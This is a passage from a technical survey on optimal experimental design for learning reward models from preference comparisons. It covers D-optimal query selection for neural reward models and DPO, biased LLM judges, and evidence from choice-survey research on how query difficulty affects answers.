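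For $K$ weights and $N \geq K^2$ answers, they prove that the expected regret is at most about

$$30\,\frac{K+2}{\sqrt N}\,\sqrt{\log\frac{4N+1}{K^{1-1/K}}} + \frac{31}{\sqrt N} .$$

They also prove that every method has a regret of at least $K e^{-5}/(4\sqrt N)$ for some prompts, responses and weights, if $K$ is at least 16. Both bounds are proportional to $K/\sqrt N$, apart from the logarithm, and in this sense the method is optimal. Zhao and Jun give the same typical rate for APO and similar methods.

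The constants in the two bounds differ so much that, with 16 weights and a million answers, the upper bound on the regret is 1.95 and the lower bound is 0.00003. Scheid and colleagues assume the feature vectors and the weight vector have a length of at most 1, so the regret can never exceed 2, and the upper bound rules out almost nothing even after a million answers. The same assumption means the better response never wins more than 88% of the time, and allowing larger differences would make the constant worse. They report no experiments that would show where between the two bounds the real regret lies.

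A worst-case rate is also the same for easy and hard pools. If the best response to every prompt is clearly better than the others, the regret drops to zero once the estimates are good enough to identify it, but the bound keeps falling slowly with $\sqrt N$. The guarantees are therefore a poor basis for choosing between selection rules. Worst-case analysis is more useful for showing what no rule can do. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret that approaches zero if an adversary chooses the prompts and reveals them one at a time.

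### Using the answers for a later decision

The designer of the robot study could ask only (1, −1) and settle the choice between fast and careful work with half as many answers as an even split between (1, −1) and (1, 1) would need. But suppose the owner later considers buying a motor that would make careful runs fast as well. The motor's value depends on the weight on speed alone, and answers to (1, −1) contain no information about the sum of the weights. However many of these answers the designer collects, the standard deviation of the speed weight can't fall from its initial 2 to below 1.4.

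Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL has the same limitation. It finds a good policy for one environment, but its reward estimate might generalize poorly to others. If a new wall in the food example blocked the way to the cherry, the estimate would not show whether the cherry was worth a detour. Lindner and colleagues suggest selecting queries for a range of environments instead. A designer with a linear reward can do something similar by adding a row to $L$ for each decision that might come up. Including a decision seems to matter more than weighting it exactly. In Toubia and Hauser's simulations, designs that wrongly treated all decisions as equally important still beat the orthogonal design 96% of the time.

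A narrow target helps more when the decision depends on less of the reward function. In the surveys, most weights affected some decision, and focusing on those decisions typically reduced the number of answers needed by only around 10%. The extra answers are worth collecting if other people can reuse the data. In the corridor tasks, most of the places the robot could reach were irrelevant at any given time, and the narrow target cut regret by about 80% or more. Preference data for language models usually have to cover many prompts and sometimes several generations of models, so a broad design is the safer default, with extra queries for decisions that are both important and still uncertain.

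## Optimal design for neural reward models

The designs so far use features that were fixed before the first query, but a neural reward model learns its own. It turns a text into a list of numbers, often thousands, and its last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Training changes the numbers as well as the weights, so two responses with almost identical numbers at first may have a long difference vector after training on a thousand answers.

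Nobody can set each feature of a text to a chosen level, so a program can either select pairs from existing texts or steer the model that generates the texts.

### The last hidden layer as a list of features

For a network with a million parameters, the full Fisher information matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, avoid this by applying D-optimality to the last layer only. They treat the output of the last hidden layer as the feature vector $\phi$, so the reward is again $w \cdot \phi$ and the usual formula for the information in a comparison applies. Each round has five steps:

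1. Train the reward network on all the answers so far.
2. For each candidate pair, compute the difference vector $x$ between the last-layer features of the two responses.
3. Use the network's own rewards to predict the choice probability $\hat p$.
4. Select a batch of pairs with a large determinant of $\sum \hat p(1-\hat p)\,xx^\top$.
5. Collect the answers and retrain the whole network, which gives new features for the next round.

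A variant accounts for past answers by adding their information to the sum in the fourth step. Retraining changes the features, so the program then has to recompute the old difference vectors.

The method assumes that the learned features are correct, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are. It also can't select queries to find distinctions that the network doesn't yet represent. Suppose the clips of the table-clearing robot have never shown a breakage, and the network gives a run with a broken plate the same features as a run without one. The difference vector between these two runs is zero, so the program calculates that comparing them would provide no information. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on informative embeddings, the numerical representations of text that the reward network receives as input. They suspect that it works well because embeddings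 from language models are already close to linear features.

### Selecting a batch by the gradient of the determinant

There are about $10^{328}$ ways to choose 125 pairs from a pool of 20,000. Shen and colleagues therefore give each pair a weight $\omega_i$, which is 1 if the pair is in the batch and 0 otherwise. They start with every pair included and calculate how quickly the determinant would change with each weight:

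$$\frac{\partial \det M}{\partial \omega_i} = \det M \cdot \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\; x_i^\top M^{-1} x_i .$$

Here $M$ is the information from the whole pool. The program selects the pairs with the largest gradients. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is the quantity $d(x)$ from the equivalence theorem, evaluated for a design that includes every pair in the pool once. A pair has a large gradient if its answer is hard to predict and few other pairs give information about the same direction.

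Using the whole pool also solves a practical problem. A batch of 125 two-option queries can identify at most 125 weights, so if the last hidden layer has more than 125 units, the determinant for the batch alone is zero whichever pairs the program selects.

However, the gradient scores each pair separately, so choosing the highest scores can produce a redundant batch. Suppose the robot's pool contains 90 copies of the query (1, −1) and 10 copies of (1, 1), and the designer assumes zero weights. Omitting the common factor $\det M$, each copy of (1, −1) scores 1/90 and each copy of (1, 1) scores 1/10. The ten highest-scoring queries are all copies of (1, 1), so their answers cannot identify the two weights separately. The best batch of ten would contain five copies of each query.

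Shen and colleagues also mention sampling pairs with probabilities proportional to their gradients. In this example, the two groups have the same total score, so sampling would select five of each on average. Adding past answers to $M$ corrects the imbalance only slowly. If each round used a fresh copy of the same pool, the program would still select (1, 1) in the first eight rounds. This pool is deliberately lopsided, and the problem should be smaller when rare pairs point in many different directions.

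### Results with reward models as annotators

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The rules included the two D-optimal ones, entropy, maximum difference, and the determinant without the factors $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Existing reward models replaced human annotators, and each experiment ran with five random seeds.

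In each round, the program drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each rule selected pairs from a random 20,000 of these. The reward network had three hidden layers and received fixed embeddings of the prompts and responses. For each test prompt, Shen and colleagues had the network rank 500 new responses and compared its ranking with that of the annotating reward model. They also measured the quality of the response the network ranked first.

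The two D-optimal rules outperformed the others on both measures, and their results varied less during training. Entropy and maximum difference each capture only part of what makes a comparison informative.

The D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches, down to the smallest size tested, 125 pairs. The other rules showed no clear trend. Smaller batches let the program update the features and predictions more often, and probably also limit the damage from redundant selections. Retraining the small network on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes, so with small batches, waiting for annotators would add more delay than computing.

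Shen and colleagues also applied the rules to pairs of responses to different prompts. The 5,000 responses in a round allow about 12.5 million pairs, from which they drew 20,000 candidates at random. In most cases these comparisons made learning more efficient, especially for entropy. This may be because two responses with nearly equal rewards are often similar if they answer the same prompt. A near-tie between responses to different prompts is more likely to have a long difference vector and therefore to be informative.

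The gain may not carry over to people. A reward model scores every response on the same scale, so its scores can always be used to compare a poem with a piece of code, but a person may have no settled opinion about which is better.

### Ranked lists and rare features

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend D-optimal design to queries in which the respondent ranks several answers to a question. They collect the difference vectors of all pairs of answers to question $i$ in a matrix $A_i$ and look for the shares $\xi_i$ that maximize

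$$\log\det V, \qquad V = \sum_i \xi_i\, A_i A_i^\top .$$

Mukherjee and colleagues prove a version of the equivalence theorem for these matrices: the same shares minimize the largest value of $\operatorname{tr}(A_i^\top V^{-1}A_i)$ over all questions, and this minimum equals the number of weights. For large pools, they suggest the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the question with the largest trace and moves some of the budget to it. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) uses a randomized version of this algorithm.

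The sum in $V$ overstates the information in a ranking because it counts the pairs as independent comparisons. At zero weights, this doesn't change the optimal shares for lists of equal length, because the true information in a ranking is the same fraction of the sum for every list (64% with four answers). With other weights, the design is only approximate, because $V$ leaves out the choice probabilities.

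The method, called Dope, helps most when some features rarely vary within a pair. Suppose there are 36 features and only one of 2,000 pairs has responses that differ in a certain feature. On average, random selection picks this pair once in 2,000 queries, whereas the D-optimal design picks it once in 36. If every feature varies in many pairs, random selection covers them all reasonably well, so Dope offers less improvement.

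Mukherjee and colleagues tested Dope on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of ranked chatbot answers, with five answers per question, and on 2,000 questions from Anthropic's data, with two answers per question. They simulated the feedback with a Plackett-Luce model fitted to the original preferences. With 150 queries on Nectar, Dope ranked the answers as well as the best competing method did with 500. On the Anthropic questions, Dope did as well with 300 queries as the best competing methods, including uniform random selection, did with 1,000.

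Practical projects may save less than this. The experiments reduced the embeddings from 768 numbers to ten or six and combined them into 100 or 36 features, and the simulated respondents' rewards were exactly linear in those features. The design needs no answers in advance, so it is easy to use with many annotators at once, but it can't adjust if the features turn out to be poor.

### Selecting data for direct preference optimization

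Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It treats the language model itself as an implicit reward model. If $\pi(A)$ is the probability that the model writes response A and $\pi_0(A)$ is the corresponding probability under a fixed reference model, the implied utility difference is

$$V_A - V_B = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\right],$$

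where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Training adjusts $\pi$ so that the logit model with these utilities fits the observed choices.

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) again uses only the last layer. If the log-probabilities are linear in that layer's features, up to a normalizing constant for each prompt, the first term in the brackets becomes $w \cdot x$. The second term doesn't depend on $w$, so a comparison has the information matrix $\beta^2 p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, and the reference model affects only the choice probability $p$.

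At the start of training, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so the implied utility difference is zero for every pair. The program starts from the same zero-weight assumption as the early choice designs, even though people may already have strong preferences between the responses. Its predictions become more useful during training.

Kveton and colleagues propose one algorithm for collecting new answers and another that uses existing answers to choose which part of a dataset to train on. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in the predicted log odds shrinks at a rate of about $K/\sqrt n$ for $K$ weights and $n$ answers, the same rate as in the regret guarantees for linear rewards. The proof covers the case where each prompt appears in only one query, but it assumes that the prompts and responses are diverse enough.

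*ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) departs further from the linear model. It derives a selection criterion for nonlinear rewards and computes it with the language model being trained. This addresses a weakness of fixed embeddings, since the most useful comparison for training one language model may be of little use for training another. Lin et al. report better results than existing selection methods across several models and preference datasets.

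### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts before anyone compares the responses. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, and an existing reward model predicts the choice probability $p$ for every pair. The preference variance of a prompt is the variance of these probabilities. Most responses to "Are you an AI assistant?" are similar, so nearly all the probabilities are close to one half and the variance is low. A question about hacking a computer can produce both refusals and harmful instructions, so its variance is high.

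Guo and colleagues prove that the size of the DPO loss gradient for a prompt, which determines how much the prompt can change the language model in one training step, is at most proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. Prompts with very low variance therefore contribute little to training. The bound does not show that high-variance prompts contribute a lot, and it is only ten times smaller when the variance is a thousand times smaller.

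In experiments on four datasets, training on prompts with high preference variance produced better models than training on random or low-variance prompts. On one of them, UltraFeedback, training on the top 10% of prompts with the dataset's original labels gave better results than training on all of the prompts. The method also worked when small reward models, with 1 or 3 billion parameters, were used to select the prompts.

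Preference variance favours pairs that entropy would avoid. Each pair appears in both orders, so the average probability is one half, and it follows that

$$\text{average of } p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - \text{preference variance}.$$

The prompts with the highest variance are therefore those whose answers the reward model can most easily predict. These answers can be useful for changing a language model's behaviour even if they give the reward model little new information. The method is less suitable for finding mistakes in the reward model, because if that model wrongly gives harmful and harmless responses the same score, the prompt has low variance and the program drops it.

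### Generating trajectories and choosing among them

If none of the pairs in a fixed pool contain a certain distinction, the program has to generate new options. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues combine generation with D-optimal selection in reinforcement learning:

1. Estimate the reward weights and train a reference policy on them.
2. Add random noise to the weights, with more noise in directions where the estimate is less certain, and train a second policy on the result.
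3. Run both policies to get a pair of trajectories, and store the pair without asking anyone about it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until asking about all the stored pairs would increase the determinant by a chosen factor.
5. Select queries from the stored pairs one at a time, always taking the one that increases the determinant the most, and send them to respondents as a batch.

The program recalculates the determinant after each selection and can select the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value it would have after one query about every stored pair. For the robot's pool, with 90 copies of (1, −1) and 10 of (1, 1), querying every pair would take 100 answers. If the program starts from a matrix with 2 on the diagonal, it alternates between the two queries and stops after 62 answers.

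This greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest increase in the log-determinant possible with the same number of queries. Because the determinant omits the factors $p(1-p)$, the selection may overweight queries with very predictable answers.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with preferences generated from the task's true reward. Over ten runs, the version with D-optimal selection reached the highest reward and needed far fewer queries than the versions without it. There is no guarantee of this saving in the worst case, because in some problems the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training rounds. All the evidence for the saving comes from simple control tasks.

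### Designing the policies that generate the options

Choosing greedily among trajectories still requires good candidates to choose from. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) optimizes the policies that generate the options. Its method, ED-PBRL, learns what kind of images a user likes. Each policy builds a text prompt from a vocabulary of words and phrases, and an image generator turns the prompts into images. The user sees one image from each policy and picks the best.

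With a vocabulary of 1,000 items and prompts of six items, there are $10^{18}$ possible prompts. ED-PBRL avoids searching through them by working with visit probabilities: for each policy, the probability that it is in a given state at a given step. With four policies, this takes about 24,000 numbers. The report's $J$ stands here for the number of policies, which is also the number of options in a query. Let $\bar d$ be the average of the $J$ policies' visit probabilities at one step, and let the rows of $\Phi$ be the features of the states. The approximate information from that step is

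$$\Phi^\top\left(\operatorname{diag}(\bar d) - \bar d\,\bar d^\top\right)\Phi ,$$

which is the covariance matrix of the features of a state drawn from $\bar d$.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm then improves the policies:

1. Start with any set of valid visit probabilities.
2. Calculate how much the design criterion would improve if each policy visited each state slightly more often.
3. Treat these improvements as rewards, and find the policy that maximizes them by ordinary reinforcement learning.
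4. Mix the new policy's visit probabilities with the old ones, in the proportion that improves the criterion the most.
5. Repeat from the second step until there is little left to gain, then convert the visit probabilities back into policies.

The same algorithm that searched the pool of ranked lists for the best question to add here searches for the best behaviour, which is a reinforcement learning problem. The criterion is concave in the visit probabilities, so the algorithm approaches the global optimum if it solves each of these problems exactly. The resulting policies then generate the queries, and a regularized maximum likelihood fit estimates the user's weights.

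The information formula is exact only in special cases because it depends on the average $\bar d$ and not on how the policies divide the states among themselves. Four identical policies that choose at random would sometimes offer the same option twice, and their queries would contain a quarter less information than the formula gives. This error disappears if each policy always reaches the same state at a given step, because the options then never vary by chance.

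The choice probabilities are a larger concern. The user's weights aren't known in advance, so ED-PBRL sets the probability of each option to $1/J$, as the early choice designs did by assuming zero weights. Schacht and colleagues point out that with two options and a normal prior centred on zero, the average choice probability is one half. However, the information depends on the average of $p(1-p)$. If the utility difference has a standard deviation of 4 under the prior, this average is 0.09, but the approximation uses 0.25. The method can therefore overvalue queries with large feature differences. An adaptive version reduces the problem by using estimated probabilities after the first batch of answers.

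Schacht and colleagues first simulated users with known linear preferences, such as a preference for bright and sunny images. The estimates approached the true preferences faster with ED-PBRL than with random exploration. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini acted as the respondent. It received a description of one of ten styles and repeatedly chose the best match among four images. The learned weights predicted about 60% of its choices on new queries, compared with 25% for random guessing. ED-PBRL kept this accuracy with fewer training queries, whereas random exploration became less accurate.

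Neither test used human participants. A language model that follows a one-sentence style description probably has simpler and more consistent preferences than a person choosing pictures for themselves. Schacht and colleagues also replaced the fixed vocabulary with four small language models that write the prompts. Training raised the determinant and led the models to write clearly different kinds of prompts, but the experiment didn't test whether the resulting answers improved estimates of a user's taste.

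### When random pairs work as well

The baseline for any selection method is choosing pairs at random, which takes almost no computation. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares selected pairs with random ones in online DPO, where the language model keeps writing new responses during training and learns from comparisons between them. It covers four models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained for harmlessness, helpfulness or following instructions. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family provide the preferences and judge the results.

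Their active method follows one that Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues proposed in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). It first selects the prompts for which the language model's own responses have the highest entropy. This entropy measures uncertainty about which text the model will write, not about which of two texts will be chosen. From the responses to these prompts, the method then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward.

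The active method did not consistently improve the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Each cycle of selecting queries and updating the model took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that the responses of a well-trained language model are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to provide a good training signal.

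The active method did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. The table shows how its average accuracy on standard benchmarks changed after harmlessness training, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.6 (15.9) | +0.1 (0.4) |
| DeBERTa | −12.4 (14.1) | −0.4 (0.8) |

Some runs with random pairs lost much of the model's general ability, while the runs with active selection hardly changed it. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection also preserved more general ability in harmlessness training, but random pairs had higher win rates.

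The second stage of the selection rule may explain both results. In DPO, the size of an update is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the observed choice. If the model predicts a choice with 95% probability and the annotator agrees, the update is a tenth as large as when the model gives each option 50%. Pairs with a large implied difference therefore tend to produce small updates, which could protect a fragile model but also slow its improvement. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

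D-optimal selection may still be useful despite their results. They tested only one active rule. Its second stage, the maximum difference rule, favours pairs with predictable answers, which carry little information, and does not account for how the difference vectors of the selected pairs relate to each other. Ji et al. (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, report that another active version of DPO matched the ordinary one with about half as many preference queries. A program that takes 20 times as long per cycle may also be worth using when each answer takes an expert several minutes, though it makes little sense when a small reward model answers almost instantly.

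The experiments give reason not to evaluate selection rules only by a reward model's score. With DeBERTa, the weakest judge, some models reached win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than ten points. Even a more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better language model, and Zhao and Jun call the relation between the two an open question.

### Biased judges and archived human votes

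*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares D-optimal and entropy-based selection and checks the results against human choices. The experiments combined 32 to 512 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two chatbots, with 256 to 1,024 answers from one of 17 language models acting as judges. The selection rules determined which pairs of responses the judge compared.

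Judges can have biases that people don't share, such as a preference for long responses. Du and colleagues therefore estimate the human reward and the judge's bias together, which reduces the information in the judge's answers. Suppose the reward has a single feature, accuracy, and the bias depends only on length. Let $x$ be the difference in accuracy, $z$ the difference in length and $t$ the variance of the judge's answer to a pair. The information about the human weight on accuracy that remains is

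$$\sum t\,x^2 - \frac{\left(\sum t\,xz\right)^2}{\sum t\,z^2} .$$

If length differs in proportion to accuracy in every pair, this is zero. The judge's answers then can't show whether it prefers accurate responses or long ones, and only human votes can separate the two. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in half of otherwise similar pairs, the second term is zero and the design loses no information to the bias. This applies the old principle of orthogonality, treating the annotator's bias as one of the features.

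Du and colleagues' rule, NAOD, selects pairs by the information that remains after this adjustment and gives more weight to errors that would change the language model's behaviour. The table compares NAOD with other rules, using results averaged over all judges, budgets and 15 random splits of the data. Regret measures how much the behaviour implied by the learned reward differs from that implied by a reference reward, which Du and colleagues fitted to separate human data.

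| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

D-optimal selection halved the regret of random selection, and NAOD reduced it by a further 19%. Entropy selection did worse than collecting no new answers. These differences almost disappear in the last column, where D-optimal and random selection predicted human choices equally well. The test left little room for improvement, since even the best rule gained only half a percentage point over the starting model. The experiments also reduced the reward to two features for each judge, so they provide little evidence about selection with thousands of features.

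NAOD needs earlier human and judge answers to learn how the judge is biased. In a simulation with 960 new answers from each source, NAOD with few earlier answers did worse than a rule that ignored the bias during selection. It did better than that rule once there were about twice as many earlier answers as new judge answers.

Du et al. used votes that people had already cast, and the rules chose pairs for the language-model judges rather than for human annotators. Shen et al., Mukherjee et al., Schlaginhaufen et al. and Schacht et al. all used simulated answers or answers from other models. These results therefore support D-optimal selection for respondents who follow the assumed choice model or give fairly consistent answers. They don't show how many answers it would save with people, who may find the selected pairs unusually hard to compare.

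## How the difficulty of a query affects the answer

The information matrix is calculated as if response error were equally large in every query. However, people may well answer less consistently when two trajectories differ in eight ways than when they differ only in speed. D-optimal designs tend to use queries with many differences, so they could lose part of their theoretical advantage with real respondents.

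### Evidence that response error varies

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, measure the difficulty of a query by the entropy $H$ of its predicted answer, which is highest when all options are equally attractive. In their model, difficulty multiplies all the weights by a factor

$$c = \exp(\theta_1 H + \theta_2 H^2),$$

so a smaller $c$ means more response error. They fitted the model to ten data sets with between 567 and 13,955 choices each. Four contained real decisions, such as purchases of yogurt, and six came from choice experiments. In eight of the ten, they could reject the assumption that response error is constant.

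In all eight data sets, $c$ first falls and then rises as entropy increases, but the size of the fall varies widely. According to the published coefficients, the lowest value of $c$ is 2 to 3% below its value for a query with an obvious answer in two surveys about campsites, but 58% below it for orange juice and 64% below it for yogurt. The later rise suggests that people answer near-ties more consistently than moderately difficult queries. This part of the curve is less certain, because the choice probabilities hardly depend on $c$ when the utilities are almost equal.

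Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested how the design affects answers in 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of features and the size of the differences between levels. People answered less consistently as the designs became more statistically efficient, whatever the number of features. The effect remained significant when the model allowed people to have different preferences. Efficient designs can still be better overall, since the gain in information can outweigh the additional error.

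Studies of transport choices differ on how much a query's difficulty matters. *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) found that response error depended on all five properties varied in the study: the numbers of options, features, levels and queries, and the range of the levels. A later British experiment, reported in *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, found smaller effects than expected, and some of the more complex designs led to less error.

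In a 2012 Sawtooth Software conference paper, Johnson, Yang and Mohamed compared the importance of design efficiency and other decisions. They used 31 data sets from 29 health surveys, nearly all with two-option queries. From each data set, they drew 10,000 random samples at each sample size, ranging from 25 to 1,000 respondents, and measured how much the estimated utility difference between the best and worst possible options varied. They then used regression to relate this precision to the surveys' properties.

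| Change | Effect on precision |
|---|---|
| 100 more respondents, starting from 250 | +19.7% |
| 25% higher design efficiency | +2.3% |
| one more feature | −5.6% |
| one more feature that involves probabilities | −7.5% |
| 9 queries per person instead of 6 | +9.3% |
| 12 queries per person instead of 9 | −5.5% |

If the efficiency score measures information per answer, a 25% increase should improve precision by about 12%, as 25% more respondents would. The estimated improvement is only a fifth of that, which would be consistent with efficient queries being harder to answer. But all the surveys used nearly orthogonal, D-efficient designs, so the data contain no very poor designs for comparison. The effect of adding a feature is also hard to interpret, because the utility difference between the best and worst options is a sum over all features and can become less precise with each added feature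 even if people answer just as consistently.

### When an easier query gives more information

With the factor $c$, the respondent picks option A with probability $p = \sigma(c\,w \cdot x)$. The slope of the log-likelihood is $c\,(y-p)\,x$, so the information in one answer becomes

$$c^2\,p(1-p)\,xx^\top .$$

Suppose the owner of the table-clearing robot finds the trade-off in (1, −1) difficult, and this halves the effective weights. The owner then picks the fast but careless trajectory 38% of the time instead of 27%. The information falls from 0.197 to 0.059, or 30% of its original value. This is because a change in the original weights now moves the log odds only half as far, which multiplies the information by $c^2 = 0.25$ and outweighs the rise in $p(1-p)$ from 0.197 to 0.235. A designer who considered only how predictable the answer is would wrongly think that the query had become more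 informative.

The other queries in the example require no trade-off, so we can assume $c = 1$ for them. The plan with (1, 0) and (0, 1) then always has a D-error of 7.0. The table shows how the other plan compares.

| Factor $c$ in the query (1, −1) | Information $c^2p(1-p)$ | D-error of (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.166 | 5.8 |
| 0.72 | 0.114 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 9.7 |

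The easier plan needs fewer answers than the harder plan when difficulty reduces the effective weights by more than 28%. If difficulty halves the weights, the harder plan needs 39% more answers than the easier one.

These calculations assume the analyst knows $c$. An analyst who treats response error as constant gets biased weights. With many answers, the log odds approach 3 for (1, 1) and −0.5 for (1, −1), which gives estimated weights of 1.25 for speed and 1.75 for care. Care then seems 1.4 times as important as speed instead of twice as important, and collecting more answers doesn't correct this.

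If difficulty depends on how close the options are, $c$ changes with the weights. For two options with utility difference $u$, the information is $p(1-p)\,(c + u\,c')^2\,xx^\top$, where $c'$ is the slope of $c$ with respect to $u$. In *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*, Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek derived the information matrix for any number of options and included the uncertainty about $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. They used it to build Bayesian D-optimal designs and simulated 100 respondents for each of eight settings. The estimation error was 20 to 36% lower than with designs that assumed constant response error. For the weights alone, it was 35 to 40% lower in the settings with three options per query.

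These are large gains, but the simulated respondents followed the assumed relation between entropy and error. In a further test, assuming a curved relation when the true one was simpler increased the error by about 16%, and the opposite mistake increased it more. A designer without good data on how difficulty affects the respondents may do better with easier queries.

### Holding some features constant

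In a partial-profile query, some features have the same level in both options, so the respondent has fewer differences to compare. Kessels, Jones and Goos construct Bayesian D-optimal designs of this type in *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (2012). Their program first decides which features vary in each query and then sets the levels by coordinate exchange. With seven features, three of which vary at a time, seven queries are enough for each feature to vary three times and each pair of features to vary together once. This perfect balance is possible only for certain numbers of features and queries. In other cases, the program searches for the closest approximation.

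The program can vary all features equally often, or it can vary features with many levels more often because they have more weights to estimate. Kessels and colleagues compared both versions with a design that did not require constant features, using 15 two-option queries with six features. With one constant feature per query, the equal version needed about 10% more respondents than the unrestricted design, while the version that favoured features with many levels needed about 2% more. With two constant features, the equal version needed 27% more, and the other version lost about half as much efficiency. However, the more efficient version never held the five-level feature constant, so it does not protect against respondents who decide on that feature alone.

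The developers of JMP, a statistics program, used this approach to find out how people wanted graphs to look. Each of 239 users compared 15 pairs of output displays. The displays had seven features, such as background colour and the frame around the graph, but only three differed within a pair. The developers spread 120 different queries over the users. Two features had no significant effect, and the preference for a white report background over a bluish one remained uncertain, so Kessels and colleagues designed a follow-up experiment. No group compared displays that differed in all seven features, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped to keep four features constant within each pair.

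*Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each person received 21 queries, each about two health states described by five features, with five levels per feature. In three of the five groups, three features were the same in both options.

| Features that differ | Visual aid | Effective weights, relative to the first group | Dropout |
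|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | none | 1.00 | 13.7% |
| up to 5 | shades of purple for severity | 1.01 | 9.8% |
| 2 | none | 1.33 | 9.6% |
| 2 | highlighted differences | 1.64 | 8.2% |
| 2 | shades of purple for severity | 1.67 | 7.3% |

We can estimate roughly whether the gain in consistency makes up for the lost comparisons. At zero weights, a query that varies two of five features gives on average 40% as much information per weight as one that varies all five. Increasing the effective weights by 33% multiplies the information by 1.77, which brings it to 71%. Increasing them by 67% brings it to 111%, before counting the lower dropout. Constant features alone therefore don't quite make up for the lost comparisons here, but they do when combined with visual aids. Jonker and colleagues suspect that holding fewer than three features constant would work better still.

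Visual aids can also encourage shortcuts. In the interviews reported in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* (2026), some people counted colours instead of reading the text, and some overlooked a difference in life expectancy that had no colour.

With written responses, a designer could produce partial profiles by changing only one passage. Robot trajectories are harder to control because a faster movement may also change other features. Removing implausible options can also make features vary together. Johnson, Yang and Mohamed give an example with three levels of pain and three levels of restriction in daily life. Severe pain with little restriction seems implausible, as does severe restriction with little pain, but excluding these two of the nine combinations gives the features a correlation of 0.5. In a linear model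 with these two features, estimating each weight with the same precision then takes a third more answers.

### Fewer options and best-worst questions

Showing fewer options also makes a query easier. In the robot example, picking the best of all four trajectories gives no more information at zero weights than well-chosen pairs, so pairs are better if the two extra options increase response error at all. Pairs also take less time to watch.

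More options can also help people find one that suits them. In *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues compared queries with one, two and three alternatives to the status quo. They found signs that more alternatives gave people better matches but also made the queries harder to answer. They found no difference in the estimated value of the options.

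Asking people for the worst option as well as the best yields more information without giving them more options to read. In the four-trajectory query at zero weights, also picking the worst of the remaining three nearly doubles the information. With three options, the two picks reveal the full ranking.

This calculation assumes that the same weights and the same amount of error apply to both picks, but people may choose the worst option by its most obvious fault. An analyst can check this by estimating the weights separately from the best and worst picks. Pairs remain a strong alternative. Horne and colleagues reported at the Sawtooth Software conference that paired comparisons performed well compared with best-worst questions.

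### Letting people decline to choose

An opt-out lets the respondent reject all the options, so the designer learns whether any of them is good enough. In the regression by Johnson, Yang and Mohamed, an opt-out was associated with 12.2% higher precision, although few of their data sets included one. But an opt-out can lose information, because someone who rejects both options doesn't reveal which one they prefer. A survey described in *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* (2024) omitted the opt-out for this reason.

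Splitting the question in two avoids the loss. In *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet* (2022), people first chose between two packages of policies and then between their choice and no policy. But Karty and Yu reported at the Sawtooth conference that people reject options more often in a separate follow-up question than when "none" is one of the options in the query. The share of rejections is therefore a poor measure of absolute value, because it depends on how the question is asked.

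Allowing respondents to answer "about equal" can make a query more informative. In the model that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues used for their simulations, when two options have equal utility, the answer's information about the utility difference is 0.287 with this option and 0.25 if the respondent has to choose. At a utility difference of 1, the values are 0.273 and 0.197. These gains assume that the analyst knows how small a difference must be for people to call it equal.

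Some people may answer "about equal" to avoid an unpleasant choice. In pilot interviews for *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, many respondents felt uncomfortable deciding who should get a kidney, so the survey offered no "cannot decide" answer. At an exact tie, the benefit of offering "about equal" disappears if more than 13% of respondents choose it regardless of their preferences.

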